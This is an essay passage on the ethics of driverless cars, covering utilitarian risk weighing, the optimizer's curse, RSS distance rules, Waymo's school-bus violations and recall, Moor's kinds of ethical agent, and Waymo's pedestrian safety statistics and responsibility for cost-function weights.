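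Philosophers still disagree about how far these replies succeed. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that the problem is worse than Greaves believes. The problem also affects moral theories other than utilitarianism, because any plausible moral theory gives consequences some weight. Joanna Burch-Brown's *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014) offers a more practical answer. We have good statistical reasons to believe some patterns of action tend to have better consequences than others, so we can follow strategies based on those patterns, and stopping for people in the road is a good candidate for such a strategy.

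### Pedestrians who know that the car will stop

A planner usually leaves out how people will change their habits over the years, though it may predict how a pedestrian will react in the next few seconds. Adam Millard-Ball analysed this in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018), using a version of the game of chicken. A driver and a pedestrian each want to go first, and a collision is the worst outcome for both. Pedestrians often wait for human drivers because the driver may be distracted, drunk or unwilling to stop. If driverless cars always yield, pedestrians can step out in front of them with impunity.

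Suppose that crossing now saves a pedestrian ten seconds, worth about 5.6 cents at 20 dollars an hour, and that being hit counts as a loss of 50,000 dollars. Stepping out is then worthwhile only if the chance of being hit is below about 1 in 900,000. Few people calculate like this, but the example shows why even slight doubt about a driver is a good reason to wait, and why removing that doubt could change people's behaviour.

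For a utilitarian, this change is not necessarily bad, because the pedestrian's time counts as much as the passenger's. If the pedestrian saves ten seconds and the only passenger loses eight, people are better off overall. If four more cars are queuing behind, each with one person in it, the delays total 40 seconds and outweigh the pedestrian's gain. Millard-Ball thought driverless cars might help cities become more pedestrian-friendly, but that their disadvantage against pedestrians might also slow them down and discourage people from using them.

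The danger is greater where human drivers share the road. Someone who gets used to stepping out in front of driverless cars may do the same in front of a driver who is looking at a phone. Even a driverless car can't stop in time for someone who steps out two metres ahead, and the Tempe crash shows that it may not recognise a person at all.

A car that calculates separately at every crossing cannot solve this problem. Once somebody has stepped out, braking is almost always best, so the car brakes, and people learn that it always will. It could deter them only if it did not always brake, and the resulting injuries would almost certainly outweigh the time saved. The Munich planner gives less weight to people who break traffic rules, which is a milder attempt at deterrence with the drawbacks described earlier. Traffic lights and fences are better remedies because they reduce the conflict without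 making any car less likely to brake. How strongly people will respond has to be measured, because it cannot be worked out from the game alone.

### Picking the option with the luckiest error

Even if a planner's estimates are right on average, its estimate for the action it chooses will tend to be too favourable, because it is more likely to choose an action whose value it has overestimated. James Smith and Robert Winkler called this the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper of that name.

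Suppose a car can brake, at a known risk of 50 in a million, or take one of 20 swerves. The true risks of the swerves average 70 in a million, with a standard deviation of 10, and the car's estimate of each has an independent error with a standard deviation of 20. If all these quantities are normally distributed, the lowest of the 20 estimates will average about 28 in a million, but the true risk of that swerve will average about 62. In about 98% of cases, at least one swerve appears safer than braking, so the car swerves and usually increases the risk.

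Considering more options can therefore make the choice worse if the car can't evaluate the extra options well. Doubling the number of swerves to 40 would lower the best estimate further but make the chosen swerve only slightly safer.

The standard remedy is to move each estimate toward the average for options of its kind, and to move unreliable estimates furthest:

corrected estimate = *m* + *s*² / (*s*² + *e*²) × (estimate − *m*)

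Here *m* is the average true risk of such options, *s* is the standard deviation of their true risks, and *e* is the standard deviation of the error. With the figures above, the fraction is 100/500, or 0.2, so the estimate of 28 becomes 70 − 0.2 × 42, or about 62. The car then correctly chooses to brake.

This correction works only if the designers know roughly how large the errors are. They may know this for ordinary traffic, where they have millions of miles of data, but not for a street carnival. A cruder remedy is a rule that forbids swerving unless the advantage is very large. This rule will sometimes block a swerve that really was better, but it will also block many that only looked better because of an error.

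### The utilitarian case for following rules

Most of the reasons utilitarians give for people not to calculate before every act also apply to machines. Stenseke's example is that we may stop at a red light because the rule produces the most good overall, even if stopping does no good in this case. This is a rule utilitarian's reason, but an act utilitarian can recommend the same habit.

R. M. Hare developed the act utilitarian's version in *Moral Thinking* (1981), which distinguishes two levels of thought. At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles, such as keeping promises, without calculating. At the critical level, they use utilitarian reasoning to choose those principles and to decide what to do when principles conflict. Hare imagined an "archangel" with unlimited knowledge, superhuman powers of thought and no human weaknesses, who would never need the intuitive level.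 Real people are somewhere between the archangel and a "prole", who has those weaknesses to an extreme degree and can only follow principles.

A driverless car is also in between, although for different reasons. It doesn't get tired or angry, and it won't make an exception because it is in a hurry unless someone has programmed it to favour its passenger. That removes one of Hare's main reasons for relying on principles. But a car still has little time and incomplete information, and other people need to be able to predict what it will do. Its engineers can do the critical thinking in advance, with months of crash data, and give the car principles to use in traffic. In the parked-car example, they could calculate once that about 6.5 m/s is a sensible speed for streets where a child might emerge 5 m ahead, and store that as a speed limit.

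Stenseke and Balkenius tested a simple form of this idea in simulation. They created ten situations and gave each action in them a fixed value between −40 and +40, which the programs did not know in advance. One program tried every action, then compared all the recorded values each time a situation came up again. Another accepted any action with a positive value, which was faster but gave worse results. A third also tried every action, but then stored the best one as a rule, such as "in situation X, do Y". It achieved the same final values as the first with a twentieth of the computation.

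The experiment shows that calculating once and storing the result can save work, but its conditions suited rules very well because each situation recurred exactly and each action always had the same value. The programs could also learn by trying everything, but a car can't learn the consequences of driving into a crowd that way. Saving computing time is probably not the main reason to give cars rules. Stenseke and Balkenius suggest that, for a car with specialised sensors and extensive training, the ethical decision itself may take very little computation.

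### A rule for keeping a safe distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of driving rules that Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driving technology, proposed in 2017. In outline, a car must not hit the car in front, must not cut in recklessly, must not insist on its right of way, must take care where its view is limited, and must avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another. RSS turns these into formulas. The minimum distance to the car in front is

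*d* = *vt* + ½*at*² + (*v* + *at*)² / 2*b* − *u*² / 2*B*

where *v* is the car's speed, *u* is the speed of the car in front and *t* is the response time. The formula assumes the worst within set limits. During the response time the car may still be accelerating at *a*. It then brakes at *b* or harder, while the car in front brakes at up to *B*.

If both cars are travelling at 15 m/s (34 mph), the response time is 0.5 seconds, *a* is 2 m/s², *b* is 5 m/s² and *B* is 8 m/s², the minimum distance is about 19 m. The car behind keeps this distance even when a calculation would favour driving closer to save time. It doesn't estimate how likely the car in front is to brake, or weigh an injury against a delay.

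However, the people who set the limits have to do some of this weighing. If they assume that the car in front never brakes harder than 5 m/s², the distance falls to about 11 m. More cars then fit on the road, but a driver who brakes harder could cause a crash. The rules also need an assumption about how fast a pedestrian hidden behind an obstacle might reasonably move. Assuming a low speed lets cars drive faster, but doesn't allow for a sprinting child.

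A utilitarian might object that RSS is designed to avoid blame, so a car could obey every rule and still take a risk it could have removed by slowing down slightly. Designers can meet this objection by treating the rules as constraints and letting the planner minimise expected harm among the actions the rules allow. Fixed rules are also easier to check than a weighted sum, because a regulator can measure from a car's records whether it kept the required distance, without judging whether dozens of probabilities and weights were reasonable.

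### Passing a stopped school bus

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, because children may be crossing. Claims Journal reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, recorded 19 cases of Waymo cars breaking this rule, and that schools in Atlanta recorded six more. In one Austin case, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

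Waymo announced a software recall of more than 3,000 cars in December 2025 and said it had finished installing the fix in mid-November. But most of the incidents that concern NHTSA happened after that. On 9 November 2026, the agency opened a recall query into 2,895 cars to assess whether the fix was adequate and why the violations continued.

Claims Journal mentions no collision in the 25 cases. If nobody was hurt, someone who judges actions by their actual consequences might say that the cars did nothing wrong and saved their passengers some time. A utilitarian who uses expected utility should reject this, because 25 harmless cases are very weak evidence of safety. Even if a car hit a child in one in 50 such cases, there would be a 60% chance of no collision in 25.

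The acceptable risk is also far lower than 1 in 50. If waiting for the bus delays one passenger by a minute, the cost is about 33 cents at 20 dollars an hour. If hitting a child counts as a loss of 50,000 dollars, waiting is worthwhile whenever the chance of a collision is above 1 in 150,000. To show with 95% confidence that the risk was lower than this, a company would need about 450,000 such cases without a collision, and nobody should want to run that experiment.

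Enforcing the rule has benefits beyond the individual case. Children and parents rely on traffic stopping, and a child who trusts the flashing lights may run across without looking. Each violation makes that trust less justified. The same software drives thousands of cars, so a fault that seldom causes harm in one car may cause harm regularly across the fleet. A regulator that waited for an injury before acting would leave children exposed to a risk it could have reduced earlier.

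The case also shows that even a good rule can be difficult for a machine to follow. Stenseke observes that a rule of the form "if X, do Y" is simple to carry out only if the robot can recognise X and Y is always the right response. Here the car must recognise the bus and its lights or stop arm, and wait for as long as those signals apply. The defect that Waymo tried to fix could make a car drive past the bus after slowing down or stopping. NHTSA has not yet established the cause of the later violations.

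### Rules that block a better action

A rule can also prevent a car from doing something plainly better. Suppose a fallen branch blocks a car's lane on an empty road with a clear view ahead. A car forbidden to cross the centre line will wait until somebody moves the branch, though driving around it would harm nobody. Critics of rule utilitarianism call obedience in such cases "rule worship", because the only reason to have the rule is that it usually does good.

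In *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to relax traffic rules temporarily. Their planner's cost function has separate terms for path length, smoothness, distance from obstacles and obedience to traffic rules. Normally, the weight on traffic rules is so large that the planner treats forbidden areas much like obstacles. A supervising program gives the car's behaviour a score between 0 and 1 from each of three points of view. A policymaker wants the car to stay in its lane, a cyclist wants safety and comfort, and the driver wants to arrive quickly. If any score falls below 0.7, the car plans again and may give traffic rules less weight.

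In a simulation, a car came up behind a slow cyclist on a narrow two-way road. Without the supervising program, the car stayed behind the cyclist and reached its goal in 35 seconds. When the program was running, the driver's score fell below 0.7 after 11.5 seconds. The car then briefly crossed into the opposite lane, passed the cyclist and reached its goal in 18 seconds. The cyclist benefited too, because being followed closely for a long time is unpleasant.

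This was a single simulated scene, and Suryana and colleagues describe no oncoming traffic in it. The driver's impatience triggered the change, but impatience shows only that someone is dissatisfied, not that breaking the rule would do more good. The researchers acknowledge that their method does not settle what to do when people's reasons conflict. Using the same threshold of 0.7 for everyone is also questionable, since a cyclist's safety matters much more than a few seconds of waiting.

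A utilitarian would compare the benefits with the risk directly. Saving one passenger 17 seconds is worth about 9 cents. If a head-on crash would seriously injure two people, and each injury is valued at 500,000 dollars, the time saved justifies overtaking only when the chance of a crash is below about 1 in 11 million. The cyclist's relief raises that limit somewhat. The risk may well be low enough on a straight, empty road, but it won't be just before a bend.

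If a car may break a rule whenever it calculates that doing so is better, the rule no longer protects anyone from errors in the calculation. Suppose a car is behind a cyclist on 1,000 occasions, and crossing the line would be better on 50 of them, by 10 cents each time, for a total possible gain of 5 dollars. If the car wrongly crosses on 1% of the other 950 occasions, and each mistake carries a one in a million chance of a crash that counts as a loss of a million dollars, the expected loss is about 9.50 dollars. Because this is more than the possible gain, the car should keep to the rule, even though its judgement is correct 99% of the time.

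It is often better to write the exception into the rule. The British Highway Code lets drivers cross a solid white line to overtake a cyclist travelling at 10 mph or less, if the road is clear. A car can measure the cyclist's speed accurately and wait until it can see far ahead, so it is less likely to make a mistake than if it had to work out for itself whether breaking the law would do more good than harm.

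## Does avoiding pedestrians show that a car is utilitarian, or ethical?

Alaieri and Vellino describe a car that detects pedestrians and avoids them or stops. Almost everyone would approve of this behaviour, not only utilitarians, so it is poor evidence that the car follows utilitarianism. Whether the behaviour shows that the car is ethical depends on what we require of an ethical agent.

### Three cars that all brake

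Alaieri and Vellino mention a rival theory, the philosopher Bernard Gert's list of ten duties, which include not killing, not causing pain, not disabling anyone and obeying the law. A car that ran over somebody on a crossing would probably violate all four. A car that protected only its owner would also brake, because a collision can injure the owner, damage the car and lead to a lawsuit.

Predicting consequences doesn't show that a car is utilitarian either. A duty-following car also has to work out where people will be to avoid killing them. The philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper, whom Winfield quotes on Robohub, thinks consequences have to matter at least somewhat in any plausible moral theory.

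We need cases where the theories recommend different actions to tell them apart. In this table, the utilitarian car minimises expected harm to everyone, counting delay as a harm. The duty-following car obeys the law and never steers at anyone. The third car considers only its owner's injuries, time and money.

| Case | Utilitarian car | Duty-following car | Owner-protecting car | Do they differ? |
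|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road | Drives on | Drives on | Drives on | No |
| Pedestrian ahead, with room to stop | Brakes | Brakes | Brakes | No |
| Needless delay: a red light at a junction that is clearly empty | Drives on | Waits | Drives on, unless the owner might be fined | Yes |
| Brakes have failed, with five people ahead and one to the side | Swerves into the one | Stays on course | Takes the path that is safer for its owner | Yes |
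| Pedestrian crossing illegally, whom only a stop that gives the owner whiplash will save | Brakes hard | Brakes hard | Brakes gently, unless hitting the pedestrian would cost the owner more | Only the owner-protecting car |

Even these verdicts depend on the version of each theory. A rule utilitarian's car might wait at the red light. Someone who believes in duties might steer toward the one person if they agree with Foot that the driver kills in either case.

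Suppose the three designs seem equally likely at first, and each would stop for a visible pedestrian 999 times in 1,000. After we watch a car make a thousand such stops, the designs are still equally likely. We would learn more by watching the car once at a red light at an empty junction. If the utilitarian car drives through 90% of the time and the duty-following car 1% of the time, seeing a car drive through multiplies the odds of the utilitarian design over the duty-following one by 90. But a faulty car might also drive through. For example, a software defect was a much better explanation than a moral theory for why Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses.

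Reading the weights in the cost function is a more reliable way to tell whether a car is utilitarian than watching it drive. However, a rule utilitarian and someone who believes in duties might write the same line of code forbidding the car to pass a red light. They would disagree about why the rule should exist, and nobody could settle that disagreement by inspecting the car.

### Acting for the right reasons

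Alaieri and Vellino require an ethical robot to behave well and its action to result from a process that morally obliges the robot to perform it. The second requirement fits badly with their utilitarian argument, because for a utilitarian even a reflex can be the right action.

The requirement is closer to Immanuel Kant's ethics. Kant described a shopkeeper who charges everyone a fair price because honesty is good for business. For Kant, this action has no moral worth, because the shopkeeper does his duty out of self-interest. The owner-protecting car resembles this shopkeeper when it brakes to avoid a lawsuit.

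A utilitarian still has a practical reason to care about the process, because it determines what the car will do in new situations. Uber's software treated crossing the road as a possible goal only for pedestrians at crosswalks, so good behaviour at crosswalks would have been weak evidence of how the car would treat the woman in Tempe.

The philosopher James Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), distinguishes machines that act *from* ethical principles from those that merely act according to them. He describes four kinds of ethical agent:

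- An ethical impact agent has good or bad effects on people, intended or not. A digital watch qualifies if it helps its owner to arrive on time.
- An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations, usually about safety, built into its design. An example is the device that warns pilots when they are near the ground.
- An explicit ethical agent applies general ethical principles to many kinds of situation, and can find a reasonable solution when they conflict.
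- A full ethical agent also has consciousness, intentionality (thoughts that are about things) and free will. Normal adult humans are the main example.

A simple emergency brake is an implicit ethical agent. Winfield gives the same label to robots that stop when a human walks in front of them, and Alaieri and Vellino describe their car in almost the same way. As described, the car would not need to reason about ethics, so it might fail their own requirement.

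Winfield considers his rescue robot an explicit ethical agent, because it simulates the consequences of its possible actions and uses ethical rules to choose among them. But he also calls it an "ethical zombie". Its code compels it to minimise harm, and it cannot justify its choices afterwards.

A risk-weighing planner like the Munich one is harder to classify because it fits the descriptions of both implicit and explicit agents. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives a safe autopilot as an example of an implicit agent, and the use of formal methods to estimate utility as an example of an explicit one. According to *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024), an explicitly ethical system must consider questions of right and wrong when it makes decisions. The Munich planner only compares costs, but its equality and maximin terms are moral principles expressed as arithmetic,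 and it applies them in all kinds of traffic. This seems enough to make it explicit in Moor's sense.

A planner that simply gives every pedestrian a very high penalty, as it might a concrete wall, is closer to the emergency brake. *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019) similarly classes a robot as implicit if its own computing only establishes the facts and it never reasons from moral principles. Li and Okhrin's program would probably be implicit by this test, because it used the Munich principles in training but does not use them on the road. It would remain implicit even if it drove exactly like an explicit planner, though for a pedestrian this difference matters less than how well the car drives. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, accepts that the difference between implicit and explicit may sometimes be only a matter of degree.

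### Can a machine be a moral agent?

Some philosophers think machines do not belong on Moor's scale at all. Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, argues that Moor's weaker kinds of ethical agent are not agents at all. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that algorithms cannot be moral agents because they are not sentient. A philosophical zombie is an imaginary creature physically identical to a person but without experiences. On Véliz's view, a machine that cannot feel pain does not understand why pain matters, and its values are only weighted items on a list.

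If an engineer set the weight on pedestrians' injuries in the car's cost function to zero, the planner would minimise the new total in the same way as the old one. Vanderelst and Winfield turned a helpful robot into an aggressive one by changing a single line of code.

Moor replies that a chess program plays well without being conscious. It needs adequate information and a good way to process it, and he thinks ethical decisions require the same. He also thinks a robot could make such decisions without free will. Many believe people need free will to resist temptation and selfishness, but engineers could build a robot that is neither tempted nor selfish.

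The reply is a better defence of machines' competence than of their moral agency, because a moral agent is usually someone we can blame, and nobody blames a chess program for losing. A crash barrier also saves lives, but we don't call it ethical. So Moor can be right that an unconscious car could make good decisions about pedestrians, while Véliz is right that the car is not a moral agent.

If she is right, a car that hits somebody does no more wrong than a falling tree, but the people who built the car and put it on the road may have done wrong. A utilitarian should therefore also assess their decision to deploy it, which affects far more people than a single stop for a pedestrian.

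### Waymo's record with pedestrians

Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 and were involved in 7 crashes that injured pedestrians. It estimates that human drivers would have had 93 such crashes over the same distance. The rates are about 2.6 per 100 million miles for Waymo and 34 for human drivers.

Waymo publishes the comparison itself. Its crash count comes from reports that NHTSA requires, and the mileage is the company's own. It calculates the human benchmark in three steps:

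1. It divides police-reported crashes by miles driven for passenger vehicles in the areas where it operates, leaving out freeways.
2. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because crash rates are usually higher in dense areas.
3. It increases the number of injury crashes, because NHTSA estimates that about 32% of them never reach the police.

The third step multiplies the human figure by about 1.47. Without it, the benchmark would be about 63 crashes, and Waymo's 7 would still be 89% fewer. Chance doesn't plausibly explain the difference either. A count of 7 is compatible with a long-run average of roughly 3 to 14, so if the benchmark is right, the reduction is between about 84% and 97%.

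In *Rise of the machines*, an independent comparison for IIHS, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read descriptions of 977 incidents involving driverless cars from several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They found that, over about 50 million driverless miles through 2024, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries.

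The evidence about pedestrians is much more limited. Waymo's cars had one reportable crash with a pedestrian, compared with about four expected at the human rate. The statistical range runs from 97% fewer crashes than human drivers to 69% more, so this result alone can't show that the cars are safer for pedestrians.

The two human benchmarks also differ. Teoh and colleagues found about 8 police-reported pedestrian crashes per 100 million miles, roughly a quarter of Waymo's benchmark of 34. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains part of the gap, and the greater weight it gives to busy areas, where more people walk, probably explains most of the rest. At the lower rate, human drivers would have about 23 crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles, instead of 93. Waymo's cars had 7, which is about 69% fewer than 23. This comparison is probably too harsh on Waymo, because the lower rate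 includes quiet suburbs and leaves out unreported crashes. The cars still do much better than human drivers, but the size of the advantage depends heavily on the benchmark.

Zipper (2026) collected objections from independent researchers in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*. Henry Liu, an engineer at the University of Michigan, pointed out that Waymo controls which data it shares and that its cars had mostly driven on streets with speed limits of 35 mph or less. Missy Cummings asked how much remote human helpers contribute. Philip Koopman objected to combining records from different software versions, since an update could suddenly make the cars more dangerous. He also noted that Waymo's cars carry no passengers for about half of their mileage in California, so fewer people are in them to be hurt. That last objection matters little for pedestrians, because an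 empty car can injure them just as badly.

The record on deaths is still too short to judge. After about 127 million miles, Waymo's cars had been involved in two fatal crashes, though they were not directly responsible for either. At the average US rate of one death per 80 million miles, we would expect about 1.6 deaths, so two crashes are no real evidence either way. Koopman has estimated that a clear comparison would take about two billion miles, or a billion according to The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*.

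Deployment could also increase the total amount of driving. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with a human benchmark of 3.77. At those rates, robotaxis could drive 5.6 miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before the number of injury crashes rose. But a robotaxi trip that replaces a walk or a train ride adds traffic without taking a human driver off the road.

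Overall, the evidence supports using Waymo's cars on the kinds of street where they have been tested, but it doesn't show that they are as safe as they should be. Teoh and colleagues point out that the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so a car can be safer than average and still drive worse than a careful person. We also can't extend the conclusion to other companies. According to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026), only Waymo volunteers its mileage, and without mileage nobody can calculate a crash rate. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, warned that current data collection is not good enough to continuously monitor a large-scale expansion.

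These figures don't show that any Waymo car calculates utility. Seat belts calculate nothing, yet they reduce deaths among people in passenger cars by 45%, according to NHTSA. If cars with simple reflexes had the same crash record at the same cost, the utilitarian case for deploying them would be equally strong. A good fleet record also doesn't justify any particular decision. The car in Santa Monica could have approached the school more slowly, even if the fleet is safer than human drivers overall.

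### Is a cost figure an explanation?

Alaieri and Vellino think people will trust robots only if they have repeated good experiences with them and can predict or explain what they do. They imagine a robot that solves a complicated utilitarian problem correctly but makes a choice that surprises people. A person who can't follow the calculation may wrongly conclude that the robot acted unethically. A clear explanation could correct the mistake, and might eventually convince people that robots make better ethical decisions than humans do.

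Suppose a car brakes sharply beside someone standing at the kerb, and the passenger asks why. Using the figures from the first braking table, the car could display "braking −2, continuing −20". That answer is accurate, since the car chose the action with the higher number, but it gives the passenger no way to judge the choice.

A better answer would be that the car estimated a 2% chance of killing the person at the kerb, and would have driven on if the chance had been below 1 in 500. The passenger could then question the estimate, perhaps because the person was facing away from the road. The two totals would also hide how little weight the car gives a death compared with a short delay, which somebody could object to if they saw the separate values.

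A cost figure can be part of an explanation if the car also reports the probabilities and weights behind it, and what would have changed its choice. The car can report that it weighted everyone equally, but to justify the choice, somebody has to argue that equal weights are right. Moor thinks asking robots for justifications would be the most credible test of their ethical competence, because people disagree too much for their own decisions to serve as a standard. But a persuasive justification can be false. A program that produced plausible reasons afterwards might win people's trust without describing what had made the car brake.

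Alaieri and Vellino expect rule-based robots to be easy to explain and neural networks to be hard. Their example of a network is AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with moves that even its developers struggled to explain. A planner with a fixed cost function is somewhere in between. Its arithmetic is easy to record, but a neural network may have produced the 2%. Alaieri and Vellino recommend a hybrid, in which firm rules exclude some actions and the robot calculates which of the rest is best. The car could then explain which rule excluded an action, or why the action it chose scored better than the others.

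AlphaGo is also a counterexample to the idea that trust always needs explanations. People could see that it was good at Go because it won, even if they didn't understand its moves. Similarly, a pedestrian can reasonably trust a fleet with a good safety record. But Go has an agreed way of scoring, whereas people disagree about which person a car should have spared. A fleet's safety record cannot settle that disagreement, so explanations are most useful in such cases.

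### Who answers for the weights

According to Alaieri and Vellino, manufacturers and users are responsible for a robot whose actions are entirely predictable. They compare robots that learn their own principles from experience to children who gradually learn to make their own decisions, and conclude that these robots should be considered responsible for what they do.

The first claim is convincing for a planner with fixed weights. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* argues that a machine running on a table of instructions it cannot modify is not a moral agent, and that its designer bears full responsibility for its behaviour. *Specifying Agent Ethics* also leaves it to the developer or deployer to ensure that an explicitly ethical system reasons ethically.

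The second claim is much weaker. Li and Okhrin's program learned from experience, but they chose its rewards and the scenes it practised on. A company that released such a program would also decide when it was ready. Alaieri and Vellino's own example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to make racist remarks in 2016. They write that many people blamed Tay, but that Microsoft accepted a kind of responsibility for not foreseeing the abuse. Only Microsoft could have tested the chatbot more thoroughly before release.

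A utilitarian would assign responsibility where doing so prevents the most harm. A car can't pay compensation, and the prospect of a lawsuit doesn't make it more careful. Moor sensibly proposes repairing a malfunctioning robot, but somebody needs a reason to repair it. If the law blamed only the car, a company could give too little weight to pedestrians' injuries, offer its customers faster trips and leave the victims without compensation.

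The company should therefore be responsible for the weights it chooses and those its software learns. A regulator that prescribes the weights should share that responsibility. Passengers should be responsible only for settings they control, as when the driver in Alaieri and Vellino's example configures a car to cause a collision.

To hold a company responsible for its weights, investigators must be able to tell a bad weight from a bad estimate. In Tempe, they used the car's data to trace the failure to how the software classified the woman and predicted her path. If a car records only the total score for each action, a company could blame the sensors for a death that happened because its software gave too little weight to pedestrians.
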